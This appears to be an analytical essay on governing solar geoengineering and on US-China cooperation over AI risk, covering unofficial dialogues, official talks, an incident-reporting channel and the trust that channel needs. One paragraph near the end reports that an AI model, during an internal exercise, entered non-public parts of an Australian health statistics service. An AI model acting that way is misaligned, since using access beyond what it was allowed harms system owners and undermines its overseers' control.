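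Martin and Moore partly answer this by suggesting that a small state might start a programme it could not sustain, expecting larger states to take it over for fear of termination shock. But they also say the shock grows the longer a programme runs, so a small state would have little leverage in the early years. If Horton and his colleagues are right, Moore should worry less about small islands acting alone and more about China, and a US-China agreement would cover every country able to act at scale against the others' wishes.

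### From aerosols to war

Official reports had mentioned the danger of war over geoengineering, but Martin and Moore thought nobody had explained it properly. In their scenario, a government announces that it will start releasing aerosols regardless of objections. A country that depends on the monsoon sees a threat to its food supply. It protests, goes to the UN Security Council and presses for sanctions. If none of that works, it may consider using force to stop the programme.

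International law would forbid the attack. The UN Charter allows a state to use force only with the Security Council's authorization or in self-defence against an armed attack, and releasing aerosols doesn't fit the usual meaning of an armed attack. But governments have repeatedly tried to stretch the rule to deal with terrorism and nuclear proliferation, and Martin and Moore cite the invasion of Iraq as a case where the law did not stop them. They expect governments to make similar arguments about aerosols, with support from frightened voters. They call the risk of war plausible and neglected.

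They are more convincing about the weakness of the law than about the likelihood of war. If only America and China can deploy aerosols at scale, the injured country would have to attack a nuclear power. Destroying a well-established programme would also bring on the termination shock, which would give that country a strong reason to hold back.

A long quarrel seems more likely. The Center for Climate and Security (2025), where Moore is a fellow, warned that far-fetched scenarios distract from more realistic problems such as disinformation and existing tensions over shared resources. If a country has a drought soon after its rival's test flights, it may well blame the flights, and scientists could not quickly prove it wrong.

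### The treaty Martin and Moore want

No treaty deals directly with aerosol injection. The 1992 UN climate convention is about greenhouse gases, and both supporters and opponents of geoengineering can cite it. ENMOD, a 1977 convention on modifying the environment, bans hostile uses and expressly protects peaceful ones. Parties to the biodiversity convention urged caution in 2010, but their decision is not binding, and the United States never joined the convention. States also have a general duty not to harm one another, but enforcement usually punishes a state after the event instead of stopping it, as The Regulatory Review's *It Only Takes One* explains.

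Martin and Moore therefore propose a binding treaty that covers only aerosol injection. It would ban unilateral deployment and require collective approval for any deployment and for any outdoor experiment above a certain size. A permanent body would monitor activity and share research, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Governments would also have to police private companies.

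To save time, they would negotiate within the climate convention or the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Governments took seven years to extend the Montreal Protocol to a group of powerful greenhouse gases, which is fast for this field. Both treaties work by consensus, so one determined country can block or dilute a text. The Montreal Protocol now looks like the better choice because President Trump ordered the United States out of the climate convention in January 2026.

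Private companies are one reason to set rules for solar geoengineering soon. Martin and Moore's 2024 article in Foreign Affairs described Make Sunsets, a Californian startup that began launching balloons of sulfate particles in 2022. According to Martin, it launched them in Mexico because Mexico had no rules against it. *As Solar Geoengineering Enters its Startup Phase...*, which Moore wrote with Imran Bayoumi for Just Security in 2025, followed the American-Israeli startup Stardust's raising of $60 million. Stardust's chief executive promised not to deploy without governments' approval. Moore and Bayoumi welcomed the promise but pointed out that a competitor might not make one and could work from the high seas. Lawmakers in 34 American states have proposed bans, and Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have passed them, but no federal law deals specifically with the technology.

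Moore thinks China could be a willing partner. He and Freymann argued in their 2023 article that Beijing and Washington share an interest in rules for experiments. Xue Lan, a Chinese professor who served on an international commission on the subject, has called for a moratorium on deployment, but his caution does not commit his government. Martin and Moore admit that their evidence about China is circumstantial.

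A ban on deploying solar geoengineering would at least be easier to check than most promises about AI or laboratories. The cheap plan needs about 4,000 flights in its first year, and satellites tracked Pinatubo's sulfur cloud in 1991. Small experiments might go unnoticed, but they would hardly change the climate.

### Rules or a ban?

More than 600 academics don't want governments to have any procedure for approving geoengineering, according to *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026). *Precaution* also welcomes a May 2026 UN Environment Programme paper, which found that solar radiation modification is not "a viable climate response." One fear is that the mere prospect of artificial cooling will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Martin and Moore share that fear, and compare the technique to a narcotic that masks pain while the disease gets worse.

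Moore and supporters of a total ban both want to stop governments from acting alone, and a ban would need much the same monitoring as his treaty. They disagree about whether countries should be able to approve deployment together later. Moore would keep that option open in case warming becomes intolerable. His opponents think an approval procedure makes eventual deployment more likely. Even preliminary steps are contentious. In 2024, a group of African countries and their supporters objected to a Swiss proposal for an expert panel, and its sponsors withdrew it.

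Young (2024), in *Who Can Govern from a House on Fire*, argues that plans to govern the technology assume a liberal international order in which states accept responsibility, and that this order is now in disruption. Her argument is a serious problem for a treaty with collective votes and a permanent inspectorate, but less so for a simple prohibition between rivals. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, though neither trusted the other. Washington and Beijing could promise not to release aerosols without each other's consent, but that would give no say to the countries whose monsoons are at risk.

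## Who would do the cooperating, and does it work when relations are bad?

Moore wants universities, companies, nongovernmental groups and *subnational actors* (states, provinces or cities acting abroad in their own right) to start working together where national governments will not. He told ChinaFile that he wrote *China's Next Act* mainly for them, because he saw room for constructive change among them. His interviewer objected that unofficial talks achieve nothing if governments ignore the results. Moore largely agreed. He said "you have to start where you can," but he called these channels "a second-best option" and said the two countries would ultimately need some kind of diplomatic arrangement.

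Moore had already proposed a narrow, practical start in 2016, with cooperation at sea. The sea suits this approach because both countries have ships there, and both lose from a collision or an oil spill even when relations are bad.

### Can companies and universities act for themselves?

Moore is hopeful because Chinese technology firms and the Party have different interests. An AI company, for instance, may want foreign customers and researchers, and it could lose both after a bad accident.

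Moore accepts the objection that the Party can overrule Chinese firms. A foreign partner can therefore rely on a Chinese firm's promise only as long as the Party doesn't object to it. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Universities are no safer. In 2018, Beijing closed a joint research project between Peking University and Oxford.

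*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) shows that Washington can also overrule its companies. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and offered it only to selected organisations. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Two months later the US government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to the model, so the company could no longer have granted the request even if it had wanted to.

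A better reason to involve companies and universities is that they know more about advanced AI than governments do. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this an "expertise-authority gap" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao points out that the people who understand the newest models cannot make policy or manage a national crisis, and the officials who can often lack the knowledge. This supports Moore's emphasis on nonstate actors, but more as advisers to diplomats than as substitutes for them.

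### What survived the quarrel over Taiwan

After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing suspended climate talks and cooperation against drug trafficking, and cancelled several sets of military meetings, including regular ones on safety at sea. Evidently, a political dispute can stop even narrow, practical cooperation.

The freeze in climate talks was short. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restart them in November 2022, and a year later their governments issued a joint climate statement at Sunnylands in California and launched a working group. That work lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025.

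Contacts outside the national governments held up better. California had signed a climate agreement with China's environment ministry in April 2022 and kept up its ties. In October 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom toured China and signed further agreements, including with the provinces of Guangdong and Jiangsu. Neither side can enforce these agreements, but they let officials share experience on issues like air pollution and carbon markets. Newsom also met China's leader, Xi Jinping, which suggests that the contacts continued partly because Xi approved of them.

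Scholars working on AI also kept talking. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, traces the center's work with Brookings back to October 2019, well before the quarrel over Pelosi. One product of that work is a shared glossary of AI terms. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student contest essay, argues that joint research on governing AI grew during Trump's second term even as cooperation on policy broke down. This is encouraging for Moore's approach, although a glossary threatens nobody's interests, so governments have little reason to block one.

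### What the unofficial talks produced

Two recent projects tested whether such talks can produce more than goodwill. Brookings and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington began the first in November 2022 to find safe ways for nonstate actors to collaborate. CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* reports the results. The organisers commissioned four historical studies, then held a four-day Track 2 meeting on climate-friendly farming in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024.

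The participants in Bellagio agreed on four promising subjects for cooperation: farming in dry regions, food waste, common ways to measure agriculture's effect on the climate, and alternative proteins. They made the most progress after dropping parts of the agenda. The meeting produced ideas, but the brief reports no joint programme that followed.

The historical studies are more of a problem for Moore. They found that rivals cooperated when each had a selfish reason. The Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox because travellers kept bringing the disease in from India and Pakistan, and the United States was paying for a vaccine that sometimes had severe side effects. Doctors and scientists did much of the work in such cases, but usually after leaders had made it possible. CSIS concluded that cooperation is unlikely to develop from the bottom up under present conditions.

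The brief's main recent example is fentanyl. In October 2023 a group of senators from both parties pressed Xi to act on the Chinese chemicals used to make the drug. Biden and Xi agreed the next month to renew police cooperation, and overdose deaths in America later fell. The brief credits the cooperation with saving lives, though deaths also fell for other reasons, such as wider use of the overdose treatment naloxone. Still, the two leaders restarted work that Beijing had stopped in 2022, which no university or company could have done.

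Bad relations harm unofficial talks too. Chinese experts told the organisers that they feared interrogation at the American border, and Americans feared detention in China. Chinese participants can also damage their careers by suggesting something outside the Party's line. Moore would fall back on these talks when diplomacy fails, but they weaken at the same time as diplomacy does.

The second project is a regular Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy, which held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials, scholars and industry representatives agreed on a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). Its AI proposals belong to the participants, and Moore has published no comparable list. They asked the two governments to

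- promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure
- make their methods for testing AI models compatible, without insisting on identical standards
- set up a dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on "loss of control," meaning AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop.

They also dealt with an ambiguity in the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. A Chinese official who agrees to discuss *anquan* may not mean the same thing as an American who wants to talk about dangerous models.

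The participants described Track 2, the unofficial talks, as often "the only functioning venue" for serious discussion and wanted to link it to Track 1, the official talks between governments. Within a year the governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. The unofficial talks probably helped prepare for these agreements, but MacCarthy and Schonander think the turning point came with Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, and official talks on AI grew out of trade negotiations. The text also recommended easing visas and narrowing controls on chips, but the governments could take up its ideas on safety without accepting either of these.

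Unofficial channels seem to reach more senior officials when relations are good. Xinhua's *China's top political advisor meets U.S. delegates* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Wang Huning, one of the Party's most senior leaders, received the Americans attending a "Track 1.5" dialogue, which mixes officials with outside experts. The American side raised the risks of AI. By then Trump and Xi had agreed to official talks on the subject.

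### The official talks on AI

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024, in Geneva. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, who had written with Moore in 2020, and Seth Center of the State Department. Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* criticizes both governments more sharply, saying that neither relied on institutions that had both technical knowledge and authority over advanced models.

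Six months later, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The channel then lapsed when the administration in Washington changed, and the two governments held no official AI dialogue for two years.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other nonstate groups, and he expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In early September, Xiao was still urging both governments to move quickly and noted that Beijing had not published an agenda.

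The trade negotiators took the next step. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that might affect national security. Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote on September 25 that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. But late that evening, the White House announced that the two countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and would create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from China's State Council, except that the American version uses "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI.

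Two days after the summit, Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, described the channel as an open line between Bessent and He with no permanent technical staff. It was still mostly a plan on November 17, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would run it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning. The governments had promised another exchange in November but had not announced a separate date, and it remains unclear whether the exchange took place.

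Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is also "involved," and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

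### How much trust do the talks need?

Sceptics point to how little the two governments trust each other. The United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American AI models, and China accuses the United States of wanting a monopoly, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Some American analysts also warn that if the United States asks for China's help, Beijing could demand concessions on other issues in return.

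The Geneva meeting gives that worry some support, as does Xiao's suggestion that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. This is a reasonable courtesy between diplomats, but it would also reward Beijing merely for attending. Bessent and He negotiate about tariffs as well as AI, which adds to the worry.

Events in November were more encouraging. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and by Bessent's account the leaders still reached their understanding on military AI. This shows that Washington did not have to loosen its controls to get Beijing to talk, though one case doesn't prove that Beijing will always keep the two issues separate.

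Supporters of the talks reply that a limited exchange needs little trust. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and share how they test models for dangers such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Neither side would promise anything in return, and MacCarthy and Schonander reject exchanging chips for safety measures. Each government would adopt a practice only if it found it useful, so neither could gain by cheating. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that the leaders didn't need a formal agreement and just had to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.

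Chinese scholars have proposed similar first steps. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao suggests exchanging AI testing methods and rehearsing accidents, jointly or in parallel. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports sharing incident reports and testing methods, but warns that China would not accept being drawn into rules that America wrote alone.

The reply is convincing for test methods but less so for the incident channel, because a warning is useful only if the other side believes it. Suppose American AI agents damage a Chinese power grid, and officials in Beijing think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning after nine in ten accidents. It might also send one after an attack, to make the attack look like an accident.

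| How often Washington would disguise an attack with a false warning | Chance it was an accident if a warning arrives | Chance it was an accident if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times in 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 times in 10 | 75% | 13% |
| 1 time in 10 | 90% | 10% |

If Beijing expects Washington to lie whenever it is useful, Beijing learns nothing from the warning. The more honest Beijing believes Washington to be, the more a warning reassures it, but the more silence alarms it too. A laboratory might hide an accident from its own government, or officials might think the accident too small to report, and Beijing could then mistake it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, sees the same danger in the lack of shared criteria for giving notice.

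OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, nothing the US and Chinese governments have published would settle whether Washington had to report the incident. The two governments could start by reporting minor incidents that the other side can check afterwards. Each could then learn whether the other's warnings are reliable before having to rely on them in a crisis.

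Verification is a bigger problem once the governments want restraint from each other. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious until the two sides have built up some trust. They are probably right that trust should come first, but the exchanges they favour need little trust because they require so little of either side. Either side could secretly break a promise to take a burdensome precaution, such as delaying a powerful model until it passes a safety test. The Shenzhen understanding already has this weakness, because no foreign inspector can watch how an army makes its decisions.

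Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs out on January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so they will have to divide their attention there between tariffs and any discussion of AI.
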